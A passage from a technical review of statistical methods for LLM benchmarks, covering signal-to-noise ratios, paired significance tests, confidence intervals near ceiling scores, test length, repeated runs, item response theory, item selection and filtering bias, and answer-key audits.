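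The plot is consistent with this theory but does not test it. Majumdar did not measure how ambiguous each benchmark's tasks were, and his theoretical limit is a fraction of information, which does not translate directly into a score out of 100. The top models might also have stopped improving for other reasons, such as similar training methods. If a later model scored far higher on the same writing tests, that would show the earlier models had stagnated rather than reached a limit.

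The high indices for writing may come partly from the formula, which assumes that each answer is either right or wrong. Writing benchmarks often use graded ratings instead. For ratings between 0 and 1 with mean *s*, the largest possible variance is *s*(1 − *s*), and the actual variance is usually much smaller.

Suppose a writing test has 100 prompts, and the first- and fifth-place models average 80% and 70%. The index is 0.76, which counts as high saturation despite the ten-point gap. If each model's ratings had a standard deviation of 15 points across prompts, the ordinary standard error of the gap would be 2.1 points, and the two models would be 4.7 standard errors apart. An analyst would need the individual ratings to calculate the actual error before treating such a benchmark as saturated or stagnant.

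## Experiments and significance tests on close scores

Researchers can survey benchmarks and grade them by the spread of their scores, but the grades can't show whether a benchmark leads to better decisions. To test that, researchers can run an experiment in which they use the benchmark to make a choice and then check whether the choice was right.

Before training a large model, developers often train small ones on several candidate datasets and pick the dataset whose small model scores best. This works only if large models' scores would put the datasets in the same order. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested this with 30 benchmarks and 25 datasets. They compared models of 60 million to 750 million parameters with models of about 1 billion, and measured decision accuracy, the share of the 300 pairs of datasets for which small and large models' scores gave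 the same order.

They calculated two quantities for each benchmark:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

noise = standard deviation of one model's scores at its last few checkpoints / mean of those scores

A checkpoint is a copy of a model that developers save during training. The last few checkpoints are nearly the same model, so differences between their scores are mostly noise.

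Signal and noise each correlated at most weakly with decision accuracy, but their ratio had a correlation of 0.79. If the calculation used all 30 benchmarks, the 95% interval is about 0.60 to 0.90. CommonsenseQA and the knowledge test MMLU show why signal alone is a poor guide. Their signals were almost the same, 0.056 and 0.054, but CommonsenseQA had about two and a half times as much noise, and its decision accuracy varied more from one set of checkpoints to another.

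An appendix compares 22 measures of spread, including the relative range. The table gives the share of the variation in decision accuracy that the ratio explained (*R*²) when calculated with some of these measures.

| Measure of spread | *R*² |
|---|---|
| Range divided by mean | 0.57 |
| Coefficient of variation (CV) | 0.57 |
| Mean pairwise difference divided by mean | 0.55 |
| Interquartile range (IQR) | 0.48 |
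| Standard deviation | 0.46 |
| Range | 0.46 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.09 |

The coefficient of variation did as well as the relative range, and the interquartile range (IQR) did slightly worse. Small differences in this table mean little. Half the IQR has an *R*² of 0.45, which differs from the value for the full IQR, although halving a quantity can't change its correlation with anything. The Gini coefficient is by definition half the relative mean pairwise difference, yet the two have very different results, so the rows can't all have been calculated the same way. Heineman and colleagues did not test skewness.

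These results support the CV only as part of a ratio. Signal and noise are both divided by a mean score, and the two means nearly cancel, so an easy test's high mean lowers the CV on its own but has little effect on the ratio.

The researchers also calculated the ratio for larger models, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the relative range fell from 0.102 to 0.018 as the models grew. Noise also fell, from 0.013 to 0.004, so the ratio only dropped from 7.9 to 5.1. On SIQA the noise hardly changed, and the ratio dropped from 8.7 to 2.0. Heineman and colleagues interpret both declines as saturation, but SIQA lost far more of its ability to distinguish between models. MATH-500 was too hard for the smallest models, and its ratio rose from 0.9 to 4.3.

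Longer tests did not always have higher decision accuracy. A sample of 1,000 ARC Easy questions had higher decision accuracy than all of MMLU, which is more than ten times as long. Changing the scoring rule often helped more than adding questions. The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the correct answer instead of marking answers right or wrong. This improved decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, it rose from 74% to 95%. The method requires access to a model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide.

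These were all small or medium-sized language models that had not been further trained into finished products, and the noise came from training. People who compare finished frontier models rarely have access to checkpoints, so they have to estimate chance error from the items and from repeated runs.

### Comparing two models item by item

The usual standard error of a gap treats the two models as if they had taken separate tests. If both answered the same items, a paired comparison is usually more precise. Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each item and calculating the standard error of the average difference. With right-or-wrong marking, each difference is +1, 0 or −1. If only model A solved *b* of the *n* items and only model B solved *c*, the formula becomes

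SE(paired) = √[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*] / *n*

Items that both models solved, or both missed, don't contribute to the gap. Suppose that A scores 99% and B scores 98% on 1,000 items. Those scores are compatible with very different patterns of errors:

| Only A solved | Only B solved | Both missed | Paired SE (points) | Gap in standard errors | Exact *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.31 | 3.2 | 0.002 |
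| 15 | 5 | 5 | 0.45 | 2.2 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.55 | 1.8 | 0.10 |

The unpaired standard error is 0.54 points in every row, so the gap is 1.8 standard errors and is not significant in an unpaired test. The paired test finds a significant difference in the first two rows. Readers can't tell which row applies from a leaderboard that publishes only total scores.

The last column gives *p*-values from the exact form of McNemar's test, which does not use a normal approximation. If the models were equally good, each item that only one of them solved would be equally likely to have been solved by either. In the second row, A solved 15 of the 20 such items. Twenty tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 4% of the time, so the *p*-value is about 0.04.

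Miller uses two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how counting wins can mislead. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on a programming test and 2.7 on a multilingual mathematics test, while Galleon leads by 2.5 on a larger mathematics test. Counting wins favors Dreadnought two to one, but only Galleon's lead is significant in the paired analysis, because its standard error is 0.7 points, compared with 2.1 and 1.7 for Dreadnought's leads.

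The multilingual test has a large standard error because it repeats each question in several languages, and the analysis has to treat those versions as a group. Neuhof and Benjamini, in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, found that model rankings also vary substantially between the subjects in MMLU, so the choice of subjects can affect which models rank highest.

### Why normal approximations fail near 100%

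The standard 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It assumes that chance variation in the score follows a symmetric normal curve, but near the ceiling it doesn't. A model that makes five errors on average might make twelve on an unlucky run, but it can't make fewer than zero.

The formula also estimates the standard error from the same score, so a lucky model gets a score that is too high and an interval that is too narrow. A model whose true accuracy is 99% makes two errors or fewer on 500 items about 12% of the time. With two errors, it scores 99.6%, and the interval misses the true accuracy because it runs from 99.05% to an impossible 100.15%. Across repeated tests of this model, the "95%" interval contains the true accuracy only about 87% of the time.

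This is worse than the 92.5% that Bowyer and colleagues found with 100 items, because their simulations drew true accuracies evenly from 0% to 100%. They don't give a number of items above which the formula is safe, because that number depends on the circumstances. For high scores, the number of errors is a better guide than the number of items.

The bootstrap, which resamples the questions, has the same problem. If a model got all 20 questions right, every resample also contains 20 right answers, so the interval has zero width. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals also contained the true value too rarely on small tests.

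The Wilson interval works better because it calculates the standard error from each candidate for the true accuracy, not from the observed score. It keeps every value *p* that satisfies

|observed score − *p*| ≤ 1.96 √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]

The 95% Wilson interval for 20 right answers out of 20 is 83.9% to 100%. For a model with a true accuracy of 99% tested on 500 items, the interval contains the true value about 96% of the time.

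Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a simple Bayesian method that starts with every accuracy from 0% to 100% equally likely, then updates on the results. After *k* right answers out of *n*, the possible accuracies follow a Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*) distribution. A perfect score on 20 items gives a 95% interval of 83.9% to 99.9%, almost the same as Wilson's.

The Bayesian method can also compare two models, A and B. An analyst draws many possible accuracies for each model and counts how often A's is higher. If A got 20 out of 20 and B got 19, the probability that A is really better is about 76%, which is far from conclusive. A paired version also estimates how strongly the models' answers are correlated. In the simulations, it gave reliable intervals on small tests when the standard paired formula did not.

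The usual objection to Bayesian methods is that the starting assumption affects the result. An even starting assumption treats all scores as equally likely, but few people would consider 10% as likely as 95% for a leading model on an easy test. Bowyer and colleagues checked whether this matters by keeping the even assumption while simulating models that were mostly strong or mostly weak. The Bayesian intervals generally remained at least as reliable as the standard ones.

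### How many items a small gap requires

An analyst can work out in advance how long a test has to be. For unpaired scores *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of items at which the observed gap just becomes significant is

*n* = 1.96² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For 98% and 99%, this gives about 1,130 items. But a test of that length would miss a true one-point difference about half the time, because chance often makes the observed gap smaller than one point, and any smaller gap would not be significant. Detecting the difference 80% of the time requires replacing 1.96² with (1.96 + 0.84)² in the formula, which raises the number to about 2,300.

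| True scores | Items for an observed gap of this size to be significant | Items for an 80% chance of detection | The same, paired (correlation 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 51% | 19,200 | 39,200 | 19,600 |
| 90% and 91% | 6,600 | 13,500 | 6,750 |
| 95% and 96% | 3,300 | 6,740 | 3,390 |
| 98% and 99% | 1,130 | 2,300 | 1,220 |
| 99% and 99.5% | 2,290 | 4,670 | 2,470 |

Pairing roughly halves the number of items required at this correlation. In each of the last two rows, one model makes half as many errors as the other. Detecting a further halving of errors takes about twice as many items, so a benchmark of fixed length eventually becomes too short to detect even large relative improvements.

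Miller gives an example with graded scores in which 969 items are enough to detect a three-point difference, and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 items. According to the table, 1,000 items are not quite enough to reliably distinguish 98% from 99% in a paired comparison.

Under the exact test, if the leader makes five errors or fewer, no later model can do significantly better in a single run, even with a perfect score. A significant result requires at least six items that only one model solved, because six coin tosses all land the same way 3.1% of the time, while five do so 6.3% of the time. Five errors give a score of 99% on a 500-item test, 97.5% on the 198 items of GPQA Diamond, and only 83% on the 30 questions of a year's two AIME exams.

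### How much repeated runs help

Most models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) shows that averaging several answers to each question makes the score more precise. The gain depends on whether the model's errors are random. If a model fails at random on 2% of all attempts, averaging ten runs removes 90% of the variance, but repeating the test changes nothing if the model always fails the same 2% of items.

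Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this on 99 recent programming problems. They ran 16 models five times on each problem, with each of two prompts, and an automatic judge marked all 15,840 programs. They divided the variance of a score into two parts:

variance = (variance between problems + average variance between runs / *R*) / *N*

where *N* is the number of problems and *R* the number of runs. More runs reduce only the second part. On average, the models passed about 80% of the problems either on all five runs or on none, so there was little run-to-run variation to remove. Even an unlimited number of runs would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, and no model's by more than 23%.

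Each model and prompt had 495 runs, five on each of 99 problems. Five runs of one problem contained only about as much information about the model's ability on new problems as 1.3 different problems, so an interval that treated all 495 runs as independent was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems. For these 99 problems alone, the same interval was about twice as wide as necessary, because the choice of problems is then no longer a source of error. With intervals that took the repetition into account, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable, including the top three models.

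Adding problems usually helps more than adding runs, but problems with reliable tests are expensive to write. Zhou and colleagues estimate that five runs per problem would be the best use of a budget if a new problem cost roughly 70 to 90 times as much as one generated answer. They used a fairly low temperature of 0.3, which limits randomness, so repeated runs could matter more at the higher temperatures common elsewhere. Miller warns against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores. Doing so changes the model's behaviour and can make it always solve an item it previously solved 60% of the time, which hides the uncertainty without making the test more informative.

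Runs can also vary more than the Rasch model predicts, because it treats repeated attempts at an item as independent draws. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, added a parameter for this extra variation, called overdispersion. The parameter greatly improved the fit on AIME 2025 and on Toolathlon, a test of AI agents that use software tools. The ranking of the AI models hardly changed, but the standard methods substantially understated the uncertainty. Repeated attempts on *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can find known security flaws in software, were also more alike than independent draws would be.

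*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that a longer benchmark does not reduce the variance from the choice of prompt, judge and temperature. The research organisation Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with one model on GPQA Diamond and got averages from 74% to 80%, a difference that is not significant on 198 questions. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools, moved scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Differences that large would easily be significant on 500 problems, even though the model was the same. A significant difference between two companies' published scores can therefore come from their scaffolds rather than their models.

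### Counting separated pairs instead of measuring range

*PRISM-VLM* (Park and Kim, 2026) applies paired tests to a whole benchmark. It covers 42 compact models that answer questions about images, which makes 861 pairs of models. The benchmark takes 6,238 items from 15 older benchmarks and measures seven qualities, such as counting accurately and keeping to a correct answer when the user objects. A model's overall score is the harmonic mean of the seven, an average that gives most weight to its weakest results.

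To compare two models, they drew 6,238 items at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, and scored both models on that draw. They repeated this 2,000 times. If the middle 95% of the score differences did not include zero, they counted the pair as separated. They then applied the same test to the older benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Items | Range of scores (points) | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|
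| Mantis | 205 | 31 | 44.0% |
| OK-VQA | 484 | 24 | 57.7% |
| GQA | 496 | 25 | 57.8% |
| AI2D | 477 | 35 | 72.5% |
| ScienceQA | 444 | 38 | 74.8% |
| PRISM-VLM | 6,238 | 65 | 97.0% |

Mantis has a wider range than OK-VQA or GQA but separates fewer pairs of models, partly because it has less than half as many items. Park and Kim therefore treat separation as their main measure and range as a secondary one.

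With 861 tests, some pairs would seem different by chance. A strict correction for this lowers PRISM-VLM's result only to 94.5%. The benchmark's length doesn't fully explain its advantage either. When the researchers cut it to the length of each older benchmark in the table, it still separated 81% to 88% of pairs. However, each PRISM-VLM item yields up to seven graded results, so tests with the same number of items still contain different amounts of data.

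The 97% figure covers all 42 models, and most pairs have scores that are far apart. Gemini 3 Flash clearly led with 0.719, and the next three models scored 0.675, 0.673 and 0.671. Park and Kim describe three other models within 0.007 of one another as statistically indistinguishable, so the models in second to fourth place are probably tied as well. Park and Kim also say they have not shown whether the separated models differ in practical use.

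### Showing that two models are equivalent

When the gap between two models' scores is not significant, the true gap may be zero, or the benchmark may have too few items to detect it. If two models have true accuracies of 98% and 99%, an unpaired significance test on 500 items will miss the difference about three times out of four, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that the models are equal.

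An equivalence test requires positive evidence that the gap is small. The analyst first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The usual method, two one-sided tests, then checks whether the data rule out a gap larger than the margin in either direction. At the 5% level, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the margin.

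Suppose two models score 98% and 99%, and the equivalence margin is two points. On 500 items, the 90% interval for the gap runs from −0.3 to 2.3 points. It includes zero and extends past the margin, so the result shows neither a difference nor equivalence. On 5,000 items, the interval runs from 0.6 to 1.4 points. The models are then significantly different, because the interval excludes zero, and also equivalent within two points, because all of it lies inside the margin.

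Near the ceiling, a margin set in percentage points can be far too wide. Any two models that score above 95% are less than five points apart, even if one makes ten times as many errors as the other. A margin set relative to the error rate, such as one quarter of that rate, would avoid this problem but require many more test items.

Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, used equivalence tests on ten chatbots. Forty-seven people rated the chatbots' answers to 62 questions by how closely they matched an expert's reference answer. Eight chatbots had average deviations of 78% to 81%, which the paper calls a ceiling. A higher deviation means a worse match, so these were the eight lowest-rated chatbots, and the result is not direct evidence about models near the top of a benchmark.

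All 28 pairs among the eight chatbots were equivalent within a margin of five points, and 24 were equivalent within three. The other four pairs had the largest gaps, about 2.9 points. Comparing scores question by question can make such a result possible with only 62 questions. An unpaired calculation from the published intervals for Llama and Qwen gives a gap of up to 6.6 points, which is outside the five-point margin. But the chatbots tended to do well and badly on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.90. At that correlation, a paired calculation lowers the upper limit to about 4.2 points.

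The two best chatbots in the study, Claude and Gemini, had deviations of 47.0% and 49.4%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Their correlation across questions was only 0.12, so pairing their results by question adds little precision. The 90% interval for their gap runs from about −4 to 9 points, so the data don't establish that they are equivalent within five points. Their averages were similar, but they differed greatly by subject. Gemini's deviation was 26% on reasoning and 83% on specialist knowledge, while Claude's was 40% and 46%.

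## Evidence from individual questions

An item-level record is a table with one row per model and one column per item, showing which models solved which items. The paired tests in the previous section compare two rows at a time. The whole table also shows how many items distinguish any models, and which models they distinguish.

### Counting the pairs that an item splits

An item splits a pair of models when one solves it and the other doesn't. If *k* of *m* models solve the item, it splits

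*k*(*m* − *k*)

pairs. Twelve models make 66 pairs. An item that six of them solve splits 36, an item that only one misses splits 11, and an item that all of them solve splits none.

*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) reports this count for IndiaFinBench, a set of 406 questions about Indian financial regulation that twelve models answered.

| Models that solved the item | Items | Share of items | Pairs split per item | Share of all splits |
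|---|---|---|---|---|
| All or none | 148 | 36.5% | 0 | 0% |
| 1 or 11 | 72 | 17.7% | 11 | 13% |
| 2, 3 or 10 | 52 | 12.8% | 20 or 27 | 18% |
| 4 to 9 | 134 | 33.0% | 27 to 36 | 68.9% |

A third of the items accounted for more than two-thirds of the test's power to separate models. All twelve models solved 143 of the 148 items that did not separate any pair of models, and none solved the other five.

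One item that splits two models doesn't put either ahead, because the next may split them the other way. Pairs of models in this study disagreed on about 93 items on average. By the paired formula, the benchmark would separate such a pair if one model got 56 of those items right and the other got 37, a gap of 4.7 points. The top two models were 4.2 points apart. Pall marked answers by matching text, so some items may have split models that gave the same answer in different formats.

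The item designers rated items as easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps, but these ratings were a poor guide to how models scored. Scores fell steadily from easy to hard items for only three of the twelve models.

### The same count among the top models

Items that split many pairs overall may split none at the top. Suppose that twelve models take an invented 200-item benchmark, and look at the four strongest separately:

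| Items | Solved by the top four | Solved by the other eight | Pairs split, of all 66 | Pairs split, of the top 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 4 | 2 | 36 | 0 |
| 24 | 4 | 4 | 32 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 32 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 4 |

In this benchmark, 184 of the 200 items split no pair among the top four models, including the 60 items that split the most pairs across all twelve models. Two models in the top four disagree on an average of only nine items, and one would have to answer at least eight of those nine correctly to be significantly better under the exact test. Over all twelve models, the benchmark still looks slightly better than IndiaFinBench, because an average item splits 26% of pairs compared with 23%.

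### Difficulty, discrimination and information

A fitted IRT model can estimate each item's discrimination, *a*, as well as its difficulty. Discrimination then enters the information formula. According to *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), an item's information at a given ability is

information = *a*² *p*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability that a model of that ability solves it. For the strongest models, what matters is the test's total information at their own ability, which may be far from the ability at which the total peaks.

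Highly discriminating items can be the worst choice for models whose ability is far above the items' difficulty. When a model's ability equals the item's difficulty, an item with discrimination *a* = 2 provides four times as much information as one with *a* = 1 (1.00 against 0.25). For a model three units more able, the item with *a* = 2 provides only about a fifth as much information as the other (0.010 against 0.045), because its curve has already flattened out.

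Even a very hard exam can measure mid-ranked models more precisely than the strongest ones. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) analysed multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that they gave the most information at an ability of −0.35, within the range of most of the models tested. Precision dropped substantially above 0, where only the two or three strongest models were. The share of information above 0 was 69% for engineering questions, but about 41% for mathematics and for the humanities and social sciences.

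These estimates become unreliable for the easiest and hardest items. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) notes that when nearly every model passes or fails an item, its estimated difficulty tends towards negative or positive infinity, and that the problem is worse with few models. If every model solves an item, the data are not enough to determine how easy it is.

### Whether the hardest items were below the best models

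Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, fitted an IRT model to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics) and GPQA Diamond. They used twelve AI models, eight that were strong at the time and four weak ones, which they included because strong models alone would have solved most of the items. Their version of IRT gives each item two more parameters: a guessing rate, which is the lowest possible chance of success, and a feasibility, which is the highest.

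Headroom here is the slope of an item's curve at the ability of the best model. A slope near zero means a better model would gain little on the item. The average slope was 0.004 on GSM8K and 0.014 on GPQA Diamond, so one more unit of ability would add at most about 0.4 percentage points to the GSM8K score and 1.4 to the GPQA Diamond score. An item of ordinary steepness (*a* = 1) whose difficulty matched the best model's ability would have a slope of 0.25.

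Zhou, Huang and colleagues found that item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the estimated abilities of top models such as DeepSeek-V3 were well above 3.0. They concluded that even the hardest items were too easy for the best models.

Those models date from 2024 and are several generations behind the leaders of late 2026. *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy et al., 2026) tested nine newer models on language-teaching tasks, and DeepSeek V3.2, a successor to V3, came only fifth. Benchmarks that were already easy in the 2025 analysis must be even easier for current models.

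For the hardest benchmarks, though, the conclusion was probably wrong. The average feasibility of GPQA Diamond's items was 0.64, which implies that no model could be expected to score above 64%. Yet the top five scores that Akhtar and colleagues recorded on it were all above 80%. Many of the items were therefore hard but solvable, and the fitted model had wrongly attributed the failures to flaws in the questions. Twelve models are too few to distinguish hard items from flawed ones, because an item that all twelve miss could have either high difficulty or low feasibility.

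The uncertainty in these fits is also hard to estimate. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* used 29,309 of the same items and found that 88% of them gave almost no information at the top model's ability. Allowing for uncertainty about each item's difficulty reduced that share to 6.5%. The same analysis confidently separated only 2 of the 66 pairs of models. That is too few, because the models' accuracies had a standard deviation of about 21 points, and a 21-point gap on that many items is about 50 standard errors. The cause is probably an approximation that greatly overstates the uncertainty in the models' abilities.

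### When a fitted model hardly changes the ranking

Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, fitted an item response theory (IRT) model to results on 820 new reasoning problems. The model's ability estimates had a correlation of about 0.99 with simple average scores across 47 configurations, each a model at a particular setting for how long it reasons.

The fitted model was still useful for correcting the data. GPT 5.4 at its highest reasoning setting returned empty or cut-off responses 2.3% of the time for technical reasons, which lowered its average score below that of the next-highest setting. Treating those responses as missing instead of wrong restored the expected order. The fitted model also corrected for differences of up to 8.2 points in how leniently the five judging models marked.

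The 0.99 correlation covers the full range of ability, so it doesn't show that the two methods agree about the leaders. Even with a correlation that high, the two methods' estimates can differ by about 14% of a standard deviation. If the abilities had a standard deviation of 0.7 units, that would be about 0.1 units, and Patel and colleagues advise against reading much into gaps that small.

GIM did have headroom for stronger models. The best configuration had an ability of about 1.63, many items had difficulties above that, and no configuration got full marks on more than about 39% of the problems. The published confidence intervals are weaker evidence of headroom. They are equally narrow for weak and strong models, but this is because the formula assumes that precision doesn't depend on ability.

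### Giving hard items more weight

Writing new items is expensive, so several groups have tried to get more information from existing ones. In *Revitalizing Saturated Benchmarks*, Etzine, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) had a fairly weak model, Mistral 7B, answer each question twice, once normally and once with the correct answer included in the prompt. They sorted the questions into 16 categories by whether the model's answers and reasoning were right. An optimiser then gave each category a weight between 0.1 and 2.0, chosen to increase the differences between models.

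The results for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, show what the weights did:

| | Ordinary score (%) | Weighted score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 79 | 46 |
| GPT-4-32K | 92 | 83 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 95 | 85 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 86 |
| Lowest to highest (points) | 16 | 40 |
| Range of the top three (points) | 3 | 3 |
| The same in standard errors | 2.9 | about 1 |

Weighting the questions more than doubled the gap between the highest and lowest scores but left the top three models as close together as before. It also made their scores less precise, because the 159 questions with the maximum weight made up 72% of the total weight. All 1,166 questions together gave about as much precision as 290 equally weighted ones. An unpaired test would separate GPT-4-32K from GPT-4o on the unweighted scores but not on the weighted ones.

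The method turned a tie at 92% between GPT-4-32K and Mixtral 8x22B into a seven-point gap, about two standard errors. But the optimiser can use the same models that the benchmark later ranks. If it did so here, it may have favoured categories where those two models happened to differ.

*EIP* (2026) calculates the question weights and the model ranking together, for 30 models and 35,550 questions. Models earn credit for solving questions, and a question's weight rises when models fail it. Nearly every good model would fail a question with a wrong answer key, so this method could give that question a very high weight.

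### Choosing discriminating subsets

A benchmark's maintainers can keep only some of the items instead of changing the weights. Zhou, Huang and colleagues chose 1,000 items in several ways and compared the resulting rankings with human votes from two public websites. The agreement column shows Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Items | SD, all models (points) | SD, strong models (points) | Agreement with human votes, strong models |
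|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20.8 | 3.2 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 at random | 20.1 | 3.0 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 with the highest discrimination | 42.5 | below 1 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 with the most information | 6.2 | 5.5 | 0.90 |

Choosing the most discriminating questions doubled the spread of scores across all models but almost eliminated it among the strong ones, because these questions split the models into two groups, with every strong model in the same group. Choosing a subset by overall spread alone would therefore have given the worst one for comparing the strong models.

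The most informative items agreed with the human voters much more often than the full set did. The published values of τ are consistent with seven strong models, which form 21 pairs. The most informative items would then have ordered 20 of those pairs as the voters did, and the full set only 13. Oddly, adding the weak models hardly increased the spread, so they must have scored nearly as well as the strong ones on these items. That could happen if the items were so hard that most models failed them, or if many were faulty.

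In *MetaEval*, Wang, Wu and colleagues estimated each item's discrimination from 80% of 213 models on a public leaderboard, then tested their selection of items on the other 20%. The most discriminating fifth of the items ranked models much as the full benchmarks did, with an average rank correlation of 0.90. Using 2.5% of the items in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, they predicted full scores to within 1.2 points on average. That is accurate enough to place a new model roughly, but not to rank two leading models a point apart.

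Many items also had negative discrimination, meaning that better models were less likely to solve them. On GPQA, scores on the 20% of items with the lowest discrimination had an unexpectedly large standard deviation and interquartile range (IQR), even though these items ranked models poorly. Scores can evidently vary widely for reasons unrelated to ability.

Selecting tasks deliberately can also work worse than picking them at random when there are few models to learn from. *cua-speedrun* (2026) used nine AI agents and chose 32 tasks from OSWorld, a test of operating a computer. For agents left out of the selection, an IRT-inspired method predicted the full score with an average error of 8.1 points, versus 5.9 for random tasks and 5.1 for random tasks balanced by difficulty. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* found that information-based selection did not reliably beat random items at recovering its own full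 ranking.

### Keeping only the hard items

Edgell and colleagues made a hard version of L2-Bench from the 267 of its 1,000 tasks on which each of the top three models scored below 80%. They describe the drop in scores as roughly 12 to 15 points, although their table gives 10.6 to 13.5. The ranking of all nine models stayed the same.

| | All 1,000 tasks | 267 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 73.4% |
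| GPT 5.4 | 84.1% | 71.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 69.9% |
| Gap, first to third | 2.1 points | 3.5 points |
| The same in standard errors | 4.2 | about 3.6 |

(The last figure assumes that scores vary as much between hard tasks as between all tasks.)

The hard version left more headroom and widened the gap between the first and third models, but it had only about a quarter as many tasks, so it separated them no better than the full benchmark did. The models ranked in the same order on both, which is reassuring but isn't independent confirmation, because the full benchmark includes the hard tasks.

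Hard subsets also tend to contain more flawed questions. *CARTE* (2026), a test of knowledge about France, re-examined 190 questions that more than 90% of models had missed. Reviewers rejected 41 of them (22%), usually because sources conflicted or several answers were defensible. Those 41 were only 1.3% of the test's 3,173 questions, but they would have made up a much larger share of a subset of the hardest questions.

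### Ranking the models that chose the items

Removing items that every model solves makes gaps look bigger without adding evidence. Suppose two models score 94% and 96% on 500 items, and both solve 450 of them. On the remaining 50, they score 40% and 60%. The gap grows from 2 points to 20, but it is still a difference of ten items, and a paired test gives the same result because it ignores items that both models solved.

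Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, describes an earlier analysis of SWE-bench Verified in which paired tests could not separate any neighbouring pair among the top 30 entries. The analysts then rescored the entries on only the problems that some but not all of the top 20 had solved. The scores spread out and three neighbouring pairs swapped places, but the tests still separated none of them.

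The more serious risk is selecting items because they agree with the current ranking. Suppose two equally able models disagree on 180 of 1,000 items, and by luck model A wins 95 of these and model B wins 85, a gap of 0.7 standard errors. If a maintainer removes the 85 items as faulty because the "better" model missed them, A will lead on the remaining items by about 10 points and more than 10 standard errors, even though it would have no advantage on new items.

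Filtering for difficulty can instead put the models used for filtering at a disadvantage. Many benchmarks drop questions that too many models on a panel can solve. Suppose a panel of four models keeps a question only if fewer than two of them solve it, and exactly one model other than A does. The question is dropped if A solves it and kept if A fails it, so A's answer can never raise its score. Li proves this in general for the answers used in filtering. On the programming test BigCodeBench, the same models were also penalized when they answered differently formatted prompts. Related models that took no part in the filtering were at a small disadvantage on that test when their family made up half the panel.

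An older study, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), found a similar effect when it filtered items against a single model. The ranking depended on which model did the filtering, and no model rose in rank when the filter used that model's own base model.

Benchmark makers still have good reasons to filter questions. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, kept the items that the most models got wrong, to keep the strongest models' scores from bunching near the top. The damage from filtering may also be limited. Among the MMLU questions that MMLU-Pro kept, Li found that unusual changes in the models' order occurred mainly among models scoring near chance and among descendants of Llama 2, which had half of the filtering panel's votes. He could not establish any reversal between the filtering models and systems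 unrelated to them.

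## Audits of answer keys and stricter scoring

Wrong answer keys can put a test's real ceiling below 100%, as in the earlier example with 25 wrong keys. Ambiguous questions can also lower the ceiling, and a model that has memorised the key can score above it. Models with tied scores may also differ in ways that ordinary marking doesn't show, such as how often they get the same question right over repeated attempts.

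Suppose a multiple-choice test has 1,000 questions. The key is right for 940 of them and wrong for 40. The other 20 have two equally good answers, of which the key accepts one. Three invented models take the test, and the third saw the key during training and remembers it for the 60 faulty questions:

| | Sound questions (940) | Wrong key (40) | Two good answers (20) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
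| Perfect model | 940 | 0 | 10 | 95.0% |
| Strong model | 921 | 0 | 10 | 93.1% |
| Strong model that remembers the key | 921 | 40 | 20 | 98.1% |

The perfect model would score only 96% even if it happened to pick the accepted answer on all 20 ambiguous questions. A model can score higher only by matching some of the wrong keys, so 98.1% is a warning sign. The third model is no more capable than the second, but it scores 3.1 points higher than the perfect model.

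The 40 wrong keys lower the first two scores equally, so they don't affect a paired test of those two models. The 20 ambiguous questions add noise, since two equally good models choosing at random would typically score about three marks apart on them. Remembered keys do the most harm because they can put the weaker model ahead.

### Rechecks of MMLU and other established tests

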